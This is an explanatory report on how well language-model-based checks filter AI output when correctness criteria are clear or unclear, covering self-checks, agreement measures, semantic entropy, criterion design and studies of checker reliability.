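# How well model-based checks can filter AI output when correctness is clear and when it is not

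## What an output filter does and what makes its job clear or unclear

An output filter inspects what a language model writes and decides what happens to it before anyone uses it. Developers often add one because language models produce fluent text whether or not it is right. The model that writes the output is the generator. Whatever judges the output is the checker, which can be the generator itself, another model, an ordinary program, or a database lookup. A filter combines a checker with a rule for acting on its verdicts. The system releases outputs that pass. It drops flagged outputs, has the generator revise them, or sends them to a person. If the generator judges its own output with no outside information, the step is called a self-check. If a different model judges the output, that model is called a separate checker.

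People also do this by hand. In *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, Woollacott (2026) reported that a survey by the research firm GWI found UK business leaders using one AI system to fact-check another. In the same survey, 56% said they had relied on AI output for a major decision and later found that the output was wrong or misleading. The figures don't show how many of those insights had been checked.

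Three tasks will serve as examples from here on. In the first, someone asks a model for a fact or a document, such as the year a factory opened or the latest inspection report on it. If the model gives a year, the checker has to establish whether it is right. In the second, someone asks for a ten-sentence summary of a forty-page report, and the checker has to establish whether each sentence is faithful, meaning that it follows from the report. In the third, someone wants a reference for each claim in a draft, and the checker has to establish whether each reference exists and supports its claim, meaning that it gives adequate grounds for it.

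### A clear rule, and the evidence to apply it

The criterion is the stated rule for what counts as correct. It is clear if informed people with the same evidence get nearly the same result when they apply it, and unclear if they get different results. A grey case is an output that is right on one reasonable reading of the criterion and wrong on another.

A checker can have a precise rule but lack the evidence it needs to apply that rule, such as a source document. People often use words like "fuzzy" or "hard to verify" for both unclear rules and missing evidence. The essay *benchmarking real work*, which is about testing software agents, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate. It gives two different reasons a task might be hard to evaluate. The goal may be unclear, or the goal may be clear but it is hard to find out whether anyone met it. Another essay, *9 kinds of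 hard to verify tasks*, compares the usual split into easy and hard tasks to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens.

All four combinations occur in ordinary work:

| | The checker has the evidence | The checker lacks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear criterion** | A summary gives revenue as $40 million, and the report is at hand | A model judges a trivia answer from memory |
| **Unclear criterion** | The report has sales down 4%; the summary has them falling "sharply" | A reference must "support" a claim, and the checker sees only its title |

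The remedies differ from cell to cell. The trivia answer can be checked against an encyclopedia, and a better-worded rule would not help. For "sharply", two careful readers can look at the same 4% fall and still disagree about whether the word fits, so a rule would help, such as one requiring a fall of at least 10%. The reference has both problems. Fetching the full paper supplies the missing information, but readers can still disagree about whether a study of nurses in one hospital supports a claim about health workers in general.

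A reader can easily be in the top right cell without noticing. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a 2018 paper that Illingworth had co-written about poetry workshops and environmental change. The summary said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, did not examine memory and contains no such figure. Any informed person with the paper open would call that sentence unfaithful, so the criterion is very clear. But Illingworth caught the error only through knowing the paper, and someone with only the summary would have had nothing to check it against.

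Much of the research on model-based checking covers only tasks in the table's top row. *Variation in Verification* (2025), for example, is limited to mathematics, factual questions and reasoning problems with objective answers. Top-row results may not apply to the bottom row. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

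### Why people expected checking to be easier

Cook (2024) argues in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an unreliable generator is acceptable if checking a solution is far easier than producing one. The developer can then use a filter to discard the failures and keep the rest.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) sorts the reasons for thinking that checking an answer is easier than producing one into three kinds. The first concerns facts. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, so a person who cannot produce a name may still pick it off a list. Something similar plausibly holds for a language model, which answers a yes-or-no question by choosing among a handful of tokens (the word fragments that models write in) but must choose from its whole vocabulary at every step when it writes out an answer. The second concerns computational problems.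 Nearly all computer scientists believe the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that for a large class of problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but has no quick way of finding one in general. The third is aesthetic, since people can recognise good prose that they could never have written.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tested small language models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. After training, the models could not produce a single correct cycle, even for networks in their training data, but they accurately distinguished correct cycles from incorrect ones.

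In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published in December 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, called it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike's examples include formal problems, spectator sports, smartphones, hiring and peer review. The essay also gives exceptions. For example, writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine.

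The most quoted statement of the optimistic view is by the AI researcher Jason Wei, from 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check, and argues that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task suitable:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
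- many checks can run at once;
- the check tracks real quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked by degree, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Wei is writing about training models, but the first four conditions also describe the best case for a filter. One of them, agreement on what is good, is the same as a clear criterion, and Wei lists it separately from speed. Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does nearly the same for code. In this report's terms, somebody has supplied the evidence in advance. That evidence can be incomplete. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps, but a name missing from the list may still be correct.

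The advantage shrinks or vanishes under conditions that are common in the three running tasks.

Sometimes the only way to check an output is to do the work again. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, gives the examples of translation and of extracting one number from a badly formatted table in each of a million PDFs. To check one of those numbers, a person must open the file, find the table and read the cell, which is the whole task. Using a second model to check the first can still help, because two matching readings are better evidence than one, as long as both models haven't misread the same blurred digit. Yang's claim that such checks are circular is therefore too strong, but each check still requires repeating the extraction.

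Length also makes checking harder. Wei concedes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. A checker can confirm that a summary sentence follows from a forty-page report by finding the right passage, but it has to go through all forty pages to establish that nothing in the report supports the sentence, or that the summary left out nothing important.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that producing a correct answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, while a checker may still have to tell right from wrong near the boundary. Checking is hard when that boundary is unclear, not simply when there are many correct answers. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but the last digit is enough to identify one. A generator summarising sales figures can avoid unclear cases by writing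 that sales "fell 4%", but the checker has to judge whatever summary it receives, including one that says sales "fell sharply".

Some evidence contradicts the expectation that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) accepts that checking is usually easier, but discusses an earlier study in which models were better at writing test oracles (the part of a software test that defines the expected result) than at identifying which oracles were correct. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also reports that training a model to produce better answers did not make it correspondingly better at checking its own. The section "Checking facts and retrieved documents" covers measurements of how much better models are at recognizing correct facts than at recalling them.

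### Misses, false alarms and kappa

A filter can make two kinds of errors. A miss is a wrong output that the filter passes, and a false alarm is a correct output that it flags. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the filter flags. The base rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before filtering. Flag precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong.

A checker's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are actually wrong, depends heavily on the base rate of wrong outputs. Suppose a checker flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. If 100 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, it flags 80 wrong outputs and 45 correct ones, for a precision of 64%. If a better generator produces only 10 wrong outputs in 1,000, the same checker flags 8 wrong outputs and about 50 correct ones. Precision falls to 14%, and a person who reviews the flags will spend most of their time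 on false alarms.

Papers use the phrase "false positive" in opposite senses. If the checker detects errors, a positive is a flagged output, so a false positive is a false alarm, meaning a correct output that was flagged. If it checks for correctness, a positive is an accepted output, so a false positive is a miss, meaning an incorrect output that was accepted. Davidson and colleagues label outputs using the second convention.

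Plain accuracy also misleads when errors are rare. If one output in ten is wrong, a "checker" that approves everything is right 90% of the time, so Davidson and colleagues count a checker as useful in that situation only if it beats 90%. Kappa applies a similar correction to agreement between two judges. They may be two people, or a checker and the reference labels, which are the judgements (usually human) that researchers score it against. The formula, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets it out, is

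κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of items on which the judges agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Suppose two readers each check 100 summary sentences and each call 10 of them wrong, but only 5 sentences are on both lists. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that both called sound, so their observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.90. By chance, both would say "sound" 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the time and "wrong" 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, much lower than the observed agreement.

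The same calculation somewhat weakens one of Leike's examples. Pairs of review committees at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper. Leike calls this rate incredibly high, given that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review. But if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, roughly the usual rate there, chance alone yields 62.5% agreement, and kappa is about 0.39. Reviewing a paper does take far less time than writing one, but that doesn't mean reviewers share a clear criterion.

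### One filter, two error rates

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 summary sentences. Careful readers who compare them with the source reports find 800 clearly sound and 100 clearly wrong. The other 100 are grey, like the "fell sharply" example. The filter flags 40 of the sound sentences, 80 of the wrong ones and 20 of the grey ones. It releases the remaining 860, of which 760 are sound, 20 are wrong and 80 are grey.

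How good is the filter? That depends on where the grey sentences go.

| | Grey counts as sound | Grey counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% |
| Share of sound sentences flagged | 6.7% | 5% |
| Flag precision | 57% | 71% |
| Kappa between checker and labels | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Wrong sentences among those released | 2.3% | 11.6% |

The checker flagged the same sentences in both columns, but the error rate after filtering is five times as high under the strict definition of "wrong". Under that definition, the filter misses half of the errors, yet its flags look more trustworthy because the 20 grey sentences it flagged now count as catches. A vendor and a critic could therefore each quote a true number from this table and give very different impressions of the same filter.

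Suppose the developer buys a better checker that catches all 100 of the plainly wrong sentences and treats the others as before. On the lenient definition, the released text has no errors left. On the strict one, 80 of the 840 released sentences are still wrong, or 9.5%, which is only about two percentage points lower than before. The developer may not even need a better model for this. If the old checker missed some of those 20 errors because it received only the first thirty pages of a report, sending it the other ten could fix them. Neither change would affect the 80 grey sentences. Nobody can say whether flagging 20 of the 100 grey sentences was too many or too few until someone writes down what "sharply" requires.

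## Writing down what counts as correct

"Is this output good?" is too broad a question to give a checker. For example, a summary of a company's report might say that sales fell sharply to $40 million in 2025. A short program can compare the figure and the year with a table in the report, but it can't judge "sharply" without a threshold. Someone building a filter therefore starts by splitting the criterion into separate conditions, then identifies which ones a fixed procedure can settle and which need judgement.

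*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives an example from finance in which a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Checking the deadline only requires comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If a developer has a program decide this, it will clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict at all, and nobody will notice, because those verdicts look like any others. Rhodes calls this mistake over-claiming. An example of the opposite mistake, under-claiming, is paying for a language model to compare the two dates. This wastes money, but anyone can detect it by counting the model calls.

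Lawyers have long distinguished rules from standards in much the same way. A rule specifies in advance exactly what complies, such as the 45-mile-an-hour speed limit in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). A standard leaves more to whoever judges the case. A grocery store must take reasonable care of its premises, for example, but the law sets no three-minute deadline for cleaning up a spill. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out their content before anyone acts, while standards usually cost more to apply, because people have to interpret them in each case.

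A filter may apply the same criterion to thousands of outputs, so writing a rule is often worth the effort. But rules can cover too much or too little. For example, the 10% threshold for "sharply" would make the filter flag the word when it describes a 9% fall in sales at a company whose sales hadn't moved by more than 1% in twenty years.

A standard isn't clear just because a model applies it consistently. In an experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a GPT model followed the law every time under both a rule and a standard. Human judges followed it less consistently. They followed it somewhat less often under the standard than under the rule, but that difference was not statistically significant.

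### Why careful readers disagree

Common causes of disagreement include:

- Permitted outside knowledge: Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, describe a statement that follows from a news story only if the reader knows that the "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club.
- Two readings of a sentence: the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact gave opposite ratings to a claim about Ben Carson's views on deporting "anyone" caught in voter fraud, because, as Poynter (2023) reported, Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and PolitiFact thought it could include any American.
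- Partial truth: a reviewer says that a method beats all its rivals when it beats most of them, which *Peerify* (2026), a test set of claims from peer reviews, labels as partially supported.
- Importance and emphasis: an answer that gives Japan's ambulance number correctly but wrongly says that ambulances charge a fee, an error recorded by Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, has failed someone who asked about the fee.
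- The reader's purpose: in *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a patient claimed that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", and annotators couldn't agree whether the patient wanted milder menstrual symptoms or no menstruation at all.

Omissions can also matter. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) counts an answer as only partially supported if it leaves out part of the reference answer, even when every claim in it is right. Someone who only checked each claim separately would pass it.

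Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking test sets and found that 9.1% were ambiguous and another 6.7% had the wrong label. The ambiguous share was probably higher in the original test sets, because a model had already removed statements that looked ambiguous or unverifiable when read on their own. People then inspected only those remaining items where models gave well-argued verdicts against the label. About 38% of the ambiguous items involved incomplete or indirect documents, 30% the wording, 20% outside knowledge and 10% numerical precision.

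Better instructions can remove some of this disagreement. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) sorts disagreements over whether one sentence follows from another into ten causes, which lie in the meaning of the sentences, gaps in the instructions, or the annotators' habits. In one example, a speaker complains that a venue isn't large enough and holds only about forty thousand people. Three of five annotators thought it followed that the venue "doesn't hold many people", and two thought this contradicted the speaker. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that clearer instructions can often fix gaps in the guidelines, but that ambiguity in the content is a different problem.

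A developer can therefore write instructions on how to treat outside knowledge, partial truths and omissions, and on how much inference to allow. Annotators in *FECT* (2025) needed an instruction about inference when a customer wrote that they were "concerned" about a missing membership card and some annotators accepted that as evidence of frustration. But no general instruction can establish whom a particular speaker meant by "anyone".

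### Can a model do the sorting?

A developer can sort five conditions by hand. Sorting is much harder for a company whose AI agent works under financial regulation, because regulators write the rules and one firm may face thousands of them. Rhodes tested whether language models could do the sorting instead.

The study used 832 conditions from six sources. Two sources supplied obvious cases: IFEval, whose instructions a program can verify, and MT-Bench, whose open-ended questions need a judge. The others were the EU AI Act, guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA, the rules of a deployed credit agent, and a synthetic set. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each labelled every condition as decidable by a fixed procedure or in need of judgement. Including variations in wording, this produced about 22,000 labels.

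Agreement between pairs of models (kappa) was 0.92 to 0.99 on the obvious cases, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on the 231 conditions from regulatory text. On the regulatory conditions, the models erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o wrongly sent 74% of the decidable conditions to a judge, and Opus sent 54%. Llama wrongly classed 37% of the conditions that needed judgement as decidable, and Sonnet 22%.

Kappa was low partly because the two models used different thresholds. GPT-4o labeled 41 of the 231 conditions decidable, and Llama labeled 145, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. With totals that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded 0.23 even if Llama had included all 41, and it was 0.20. The two models may well have ranked the conditions similarly by how mechanical they were, and differed mainly in how mechanical a condition had to be before they labeled it decidable.

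On the credit agent's own rules, all four models leaned towards over-claiming. Of the 24 conditions that counted as needing judgement, GPT-4o called 71% decidable, Sonnet 62%, Llama 46% and Opus 29%. One rule forbids the agent from setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. Because the agent fills in that field itself, a database lookup would only repeat the agent's own account, even though the rule looks simple to check. However, 20 of the 24 conditions came from rules that the company grades with both a program and a judge, so a model that calls one of them decidable is arguably half right. The other four conditions are too few to support much of a conclusion.

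Rhodes also tested whether the original instruction was too vague by adding a four-step decision procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The share of conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34% for the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA, but stayed at 33% for the agent's rules.

The longer instruction made the models agree more, but the added agreement was often wrong. They now agreed on 71 regulatory conditions that they had disagreed on under the short instruction, and their shared answer was correct 57.7% of the time. Where they had already agreed under the short instruction, they were correct 88.8% of the time, though this comparison is a bit unfair because the 71 conditions were harder. On those 71, the models' majority vote under the short instruction had been correct 49.3% of the time, so the longer instruction did help a little.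 But always answering "decidable" would have been correct on 74.6% of them.

Of the 30 errors, 29 were under-claims, which cost money but don't let violations through. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight other correct ones, accuracy on the newly agreed conditions was 75.9%. A developer would have had no obvious way to tell in advance which set was better.

Rhodes proposes a procedure called COVER, short for "corroborate-then-verify". It starts with the conditions that several models unanimously call decidable. A model then writes the check that each condition implies. COVER accepts the condition only if the check reads fields that the agent cannot write, gives a different result when the relevant facts change, and gives the same result when the record is merely reworded. An earlier version instead tested whether the check agreed with a reference model, but that agreement was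 nearly useless for telling which conditions were decidable.

COVER's results so far are modest. Of the agent's 73 conditions, unanimity alone selected 41, of which 34 were decidable, a precision of 83%. COVER's tests selected 20, of which 17 were decidable, a precision of 85%, but saved half as many judge calls. Rhodes ran these tests on only 36 synthetic records.

The study has other limits. It has a single author, and a language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text. Rhodes repeated the sorting test on 53 whole FINRA rules that one person had labelled. Agreement between the models was again low (kappa of 0.34 to 0.48), but this time they all tended to under-claim, rather than erring in opposite directions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the one reasoning model that Rhodes added had only 14 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

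### Are the models at fault, or the texts?

The models gave confident and opposite answers on the regulatory conditions, and some changed their answers when Rhodes put neutral wording around the same condition. Rhodes argues that ambiguity alone, which might divide people too, doesn't explain this, because it should make models hedge and leave each model consistent with itself. Opus changed its answer on 33% of the contested conditions and 5% of the clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44% and 7%. Sonnet and Llama showed little or no such gap in this test.

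The point about hedging is weak because the instructions forbade hedging. Rhodes also concedes that some of the conditions are ambiguous, but the study used only one human annotator, which isn't enough to determine how many.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides better evidence about people. It uses classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a speech presents climate change as a security threat, with 100 texts for each. The three authors and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts using the same written instructions. The authors didn't discuss difficult cases with each other.

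They then held out one person at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, models matched the held-out person about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. In the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. Because there were only two possible labels, the held-out person was always in the majority when the other two disagreed, so models matched the majority on about two-thirds of those texts.

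Experts also disagreed more about the texts that divided the models. For two of the tasks, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists who work on the relevant topics. These specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts that divided the models least, and 60% on the texts that divided the models most.

Clearer instructions did help in the one task where the researchers tested them, deciding whether Cold War policy advice was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. The revised instructions had sharper definitions, examples and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. They were relabelling texts they had already seen, which may account for some of the rise. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people under the new instructions,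 but two small older models did worse.

Rhodes blames the models for disagreement, while Nakamura and colleagues mostly blame the texts and the instructions. Rhodes asked models to identify what kind of condition they were given, whereas Nakamura and colleagues asked them for a verdict on a text, and a model could be good at one task and bad at the other.

The studies conflict on what it means when a model changes its answer after a small change in wording. Rhodes takes this as evidence against ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues found that most models did this more often on texts that people also disagreed about, so ambiguous conditions could have caused the instability Rhodes observed. Much of the disagreement over regulatory text probably comes from ambiguity, with each model using its own cut-off.

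Ambiguity explains the errors on the agent's rules less well, because it's fairly clear that a field the agent fills in itself can't prove that a customer consented. Nakamura and colleagues' method measures agreement and has no independent standard of correctness, so it could not reveal a mistake like that if people and models shared it. Their evidence supports their recommendation to use disagreement between models to find texts for people to review, but it doesn't show that outputs on which the models agree are safe to skip.

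The improvement from 0.27 to 0.64 is also only in agreement. Whether that is enough depends on who has the authority to set the criterion. A developer who defines "sharply" as a fall of at least 10% makes that reading correct for the filter. A bank can't settle the meaning of "material" this way, because its staff and models could all agree on a reading that the regulator rejects.

### What a usable criterion contains

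Niwa and colleagues wrote an unusually complete criterion for judging answers to questions about misleading claims on Japanese social media. Annotators separately judge each of the roughly eleven claims in an answer, deciding whether it was true on a stated date. The date matters because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. Annotators may use only pages from 1,397 approved web domains. They also record whether the claim answers the question directly or adds a side detail. Three people label each claim independently, fixed rules combine their labels, and two more people discuss the cases the rules can't settle.

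Two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. The two annotators were given the passage behind the original judgement, so the 94% does not reflect any disagreement about which evidence to use. The original labelling cost about $7.50 per claim, which is practical for a test set but not for checking every output.

A filter for summaries could use a shorter version:

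| Part of the criterion | Example for a summary filter |
|---|---|
| Unit judged | One sentence, read with the sentences around it |
| Evidence allowed | The whole report and common knowledge, but no web search |
| Label for grey cases | "Depends on the reading", with both readings written out |
| Who decides | The editor who will use the summaries |

The same parts apply to references, but the developer also has to choose among competing definitions of a fabricated reference. The section "Checking that a cited work exists" covers that choice.

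The grey label should be separate from the label for missing evidence. Peerify uses one label, "Not Determined", both for claims that are too vague and for claims that the paper doesn't contain enough information to settle. A developer who sees that label can't tell whether to fetch another document or rewrite the criterion. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real-world claims, has a separate label for claims that are readable but too vague to judge, such as "Ohio is the best state." The VeriGray labels, described in "Checking summaries", make finer distinctions.

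Annotators can also mark the claims they are unsure about. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators agreed less on claims where they had said they were unsure. A developer who keeps those marks can report results twice, counting every uncertain claim first as correct and then as incorrect, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend for averages. The section "Testing the checker against human judgement" covers how to score a checker when annotators disagree.

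Whoever decides will probably need to look at some outputs before finishing the criterion. Participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they were grading by. The paper calls the resulting changes "criteria drift", and *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool that starts from the same observation. One participant in the 2024 study gave an output a bad grade without thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Revising the criterion and regrading the earlier outputs would be better. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends recording the final definitions and their limitations, and basing the definitions on the purpose of the evaluation instead of on what the model can easily judge.

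If nobody specifies whether to read a rule broadly or narrowly, the model uses its default reading. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared five models across 56 rules and found that these defaults varied by model and by rule. Telling the models how to interpret a rule reduced their disagreement. Without such guidance, a developer who replaces the checker with a newer model may unintentionally change the criterion.

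## Having a model check its own output

A self-check is the easiest filter to add because it needs no second model and no database. The developer either shows the model its own output and asks it to judge that output, or repeats the original request and compares the results. If the model wrote that a factory opened in 1962, either check can only draw on what the model learned about that factory in training.

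Four kinds of self-check are common, and their costs for a ten-sentence output differ widely:

| Self-check | What the model receives | What comes out | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | The question and one sentence of its answer | A number from 0 to 1 | 10 |
| Agreement among samples | The original request, 20 more times | A score for each sentence | 20 full outputs and 200 short comparisons |
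| Critique and revision | The question and its answer | A list of flaws, then a new answer | 2 |
| Verification questions | The answer, then one question at a time | Separate answers, then a new answer | About 12 |

### Asking for a probability

The check that takes the least compute shows the model a question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true. The developer reads the probability the model assigns to "True" as its next token, which researchers call P(True). Some commercial services hide token probabilities, so their customers have to ask the model to state a probability instead.

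P(True) is a model's estimate of how plausible an answer is. It can mislead a filter for summaries, because a sentence can be true without being supported by the source document. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) examined errors that models had missed in summaries. Some were correct facts that the source didn't contain, and P(True) scores indicated that the models had often already learned these facts, which may be why they didn't flag them as errors.

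### Comparing several answers

A developer can also ask the same question several times. If the model knows the answer, its replies should agree, and if it is guessing, they should vary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a checker on this idea:

1. The generator writes the response that needs checking.
2. It answers the same request 20 more times, at a setting that makes its choice of words more random.
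3. For each sentence in the response, a model reads each of the 20 samples and says whether the sample supports the sentence.
4. The sentence's score is the share of "no" answers. A sentence that 15 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.75.

To test SelfCheckGPT, researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT's score was roughly the share of flagged sentences that contained errors, averaged over all detection rates. It scored 93%, while random flagging would score 73%, the share of all sentences with errors. On the harder task of finding entirely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 53%, while random flagging would score 30%.

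In the same experiment, better evidence improved the checks more than changing the checker and adding samples combined. When GPT-3 compared each passage with four samples, the passage scores had a 0.73 correlation with human ratings. Using ChatGPT for the comparisons raised this to 0.76, and using 20 samples raised it to 0.78. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised it to 0.86.

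Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed a related check that works best on short answers. It samples ten answers and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The semantic entropy of a question x is

SE(x) = −Σ p(C | x) log p(C | x)

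where the sum runs over the groups and p(C | x) is the probability that an answer falls into group C. A developer who can't see token probabilities can use each group's share of the samples.

Suppose ten answers to "When did the factory open?" fall into three groups: seven give 1962, two give 1964 and one gives 1971. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The developer chooses a threshold and flags anything above it.

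The entropy of 0.80 applies to the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the system releases 1962 or 1971. SelfCheckGPT scores each answer separately, so with the same ten samples, 1962 would score 0.3 and 1971 would score 0.9. A developer can use either measure to tell whether the model is guessing, but only the SelfCheckGPT score helps to choose between the guesses.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. They measured how often each method rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a correct one, where 50% is chance. Semantic entropy averaged 79% and P(True) averaged 70%. The models were from the LLaMA 2 generation, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller with today's models.

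Other papers reduce the amount of sampling needed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by training a simple classifier to predict the entropy from the model's internal activity. *SEReDeEP* (2025) reports that this lowers precision by about 10%.

### Errors that a model repeats

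Checking whether samples agree can catch unstable guesses, but not an error that the model makes every time. Ten samples that all give 1964 have an entropy of 0 even if the factory opened in 1962. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit and don't claim to detect mistakes that a model learned from wrong training data.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives an example in which two versions of Llama 3 made the same error on a medical question. One version's answer changed when the prompt was reworded, while the other's stayed the same. An ordinary accuracy test counts one wrong answer for each version, but checking whether a version's answers agree with each other would catch only the first version's error. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls consistent errors like the second version's "stubborn hallucinations".

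*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports a finding by Tan and colleagues that agreement-based detectors do worse than chance on these repeated errors. This is partly because the researchers selected errors that the model repeated, so the samples agree by design, whereas correct answers sometimes vary a little. A developer who releases only the most consistent answers will release these errors too, though the result doesn't mean that agreement is worse than chance over all errors.

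Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, may make this problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared 74,944 samples from the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. The harm was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems where choosing among different answers mattered.

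Althoubi tried weighting answers by the model's confidence in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. In some cases a high answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning turned off but a wrong answer with reasoning turned on. Anyone who set a confidence threshold on an older model would have to retest the threshold after switching to a reasoning model.

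*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found no sign that a developer could use consistency to find the medical topics on which a model is reliable. Models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict vulnerability.

### When good answers differ

Samples of free text can disagree even when none of them is wrong. For example, two good summaries of a 40-page report can choose different points. If only two of 20 summaries mention that a warehouse closed, a correct sentence about the closure scores 0.9 on SelfCheckGPT's scale, where 1 means that no sample supports the sentence, and is wrongly flagged as a likely error.

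Farquhar and colleagues had trouble comparing regenerated sentences in GPT-4's biographies, because a new sentence might describe the person's family where the original described their profession. They therefore split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. These answers could be compared because they were about the same thing.

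For single claims, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) instead sorts 25 samples by whether each one implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and then calculates the entropy across those three groups. The entropy is 0 whether all 25 samples imply the claim or all 25 contradict it, so a developer who copies this method should also check which group the samples fall into.

Grouping answers by meaning also requires deciding what counts as the same answer. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some sampled answers gave a television service's launch date as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year, 1998. Their method put these in different groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

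A model's answers can also disagree because a case is borderline. If a developer repeatedly asks a model whether a 4% fall in sales is "sharp", the answers may split. High entropy in the answers doesn't show whether the model lacks a fact or the developer hasn't defined a term.

### Critiques and the 2022 study

A critique explains the verdict by describing a flaw in the model's answer. The model then writes a new answer that tries to fix it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a well-known early study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, describe a flaw, and revise the summary. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique said it should mention that the setting is a video game.

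The main experiment tested whether such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Evaluators listed the flaws with or without eight critiques from the model. With critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without critiques.

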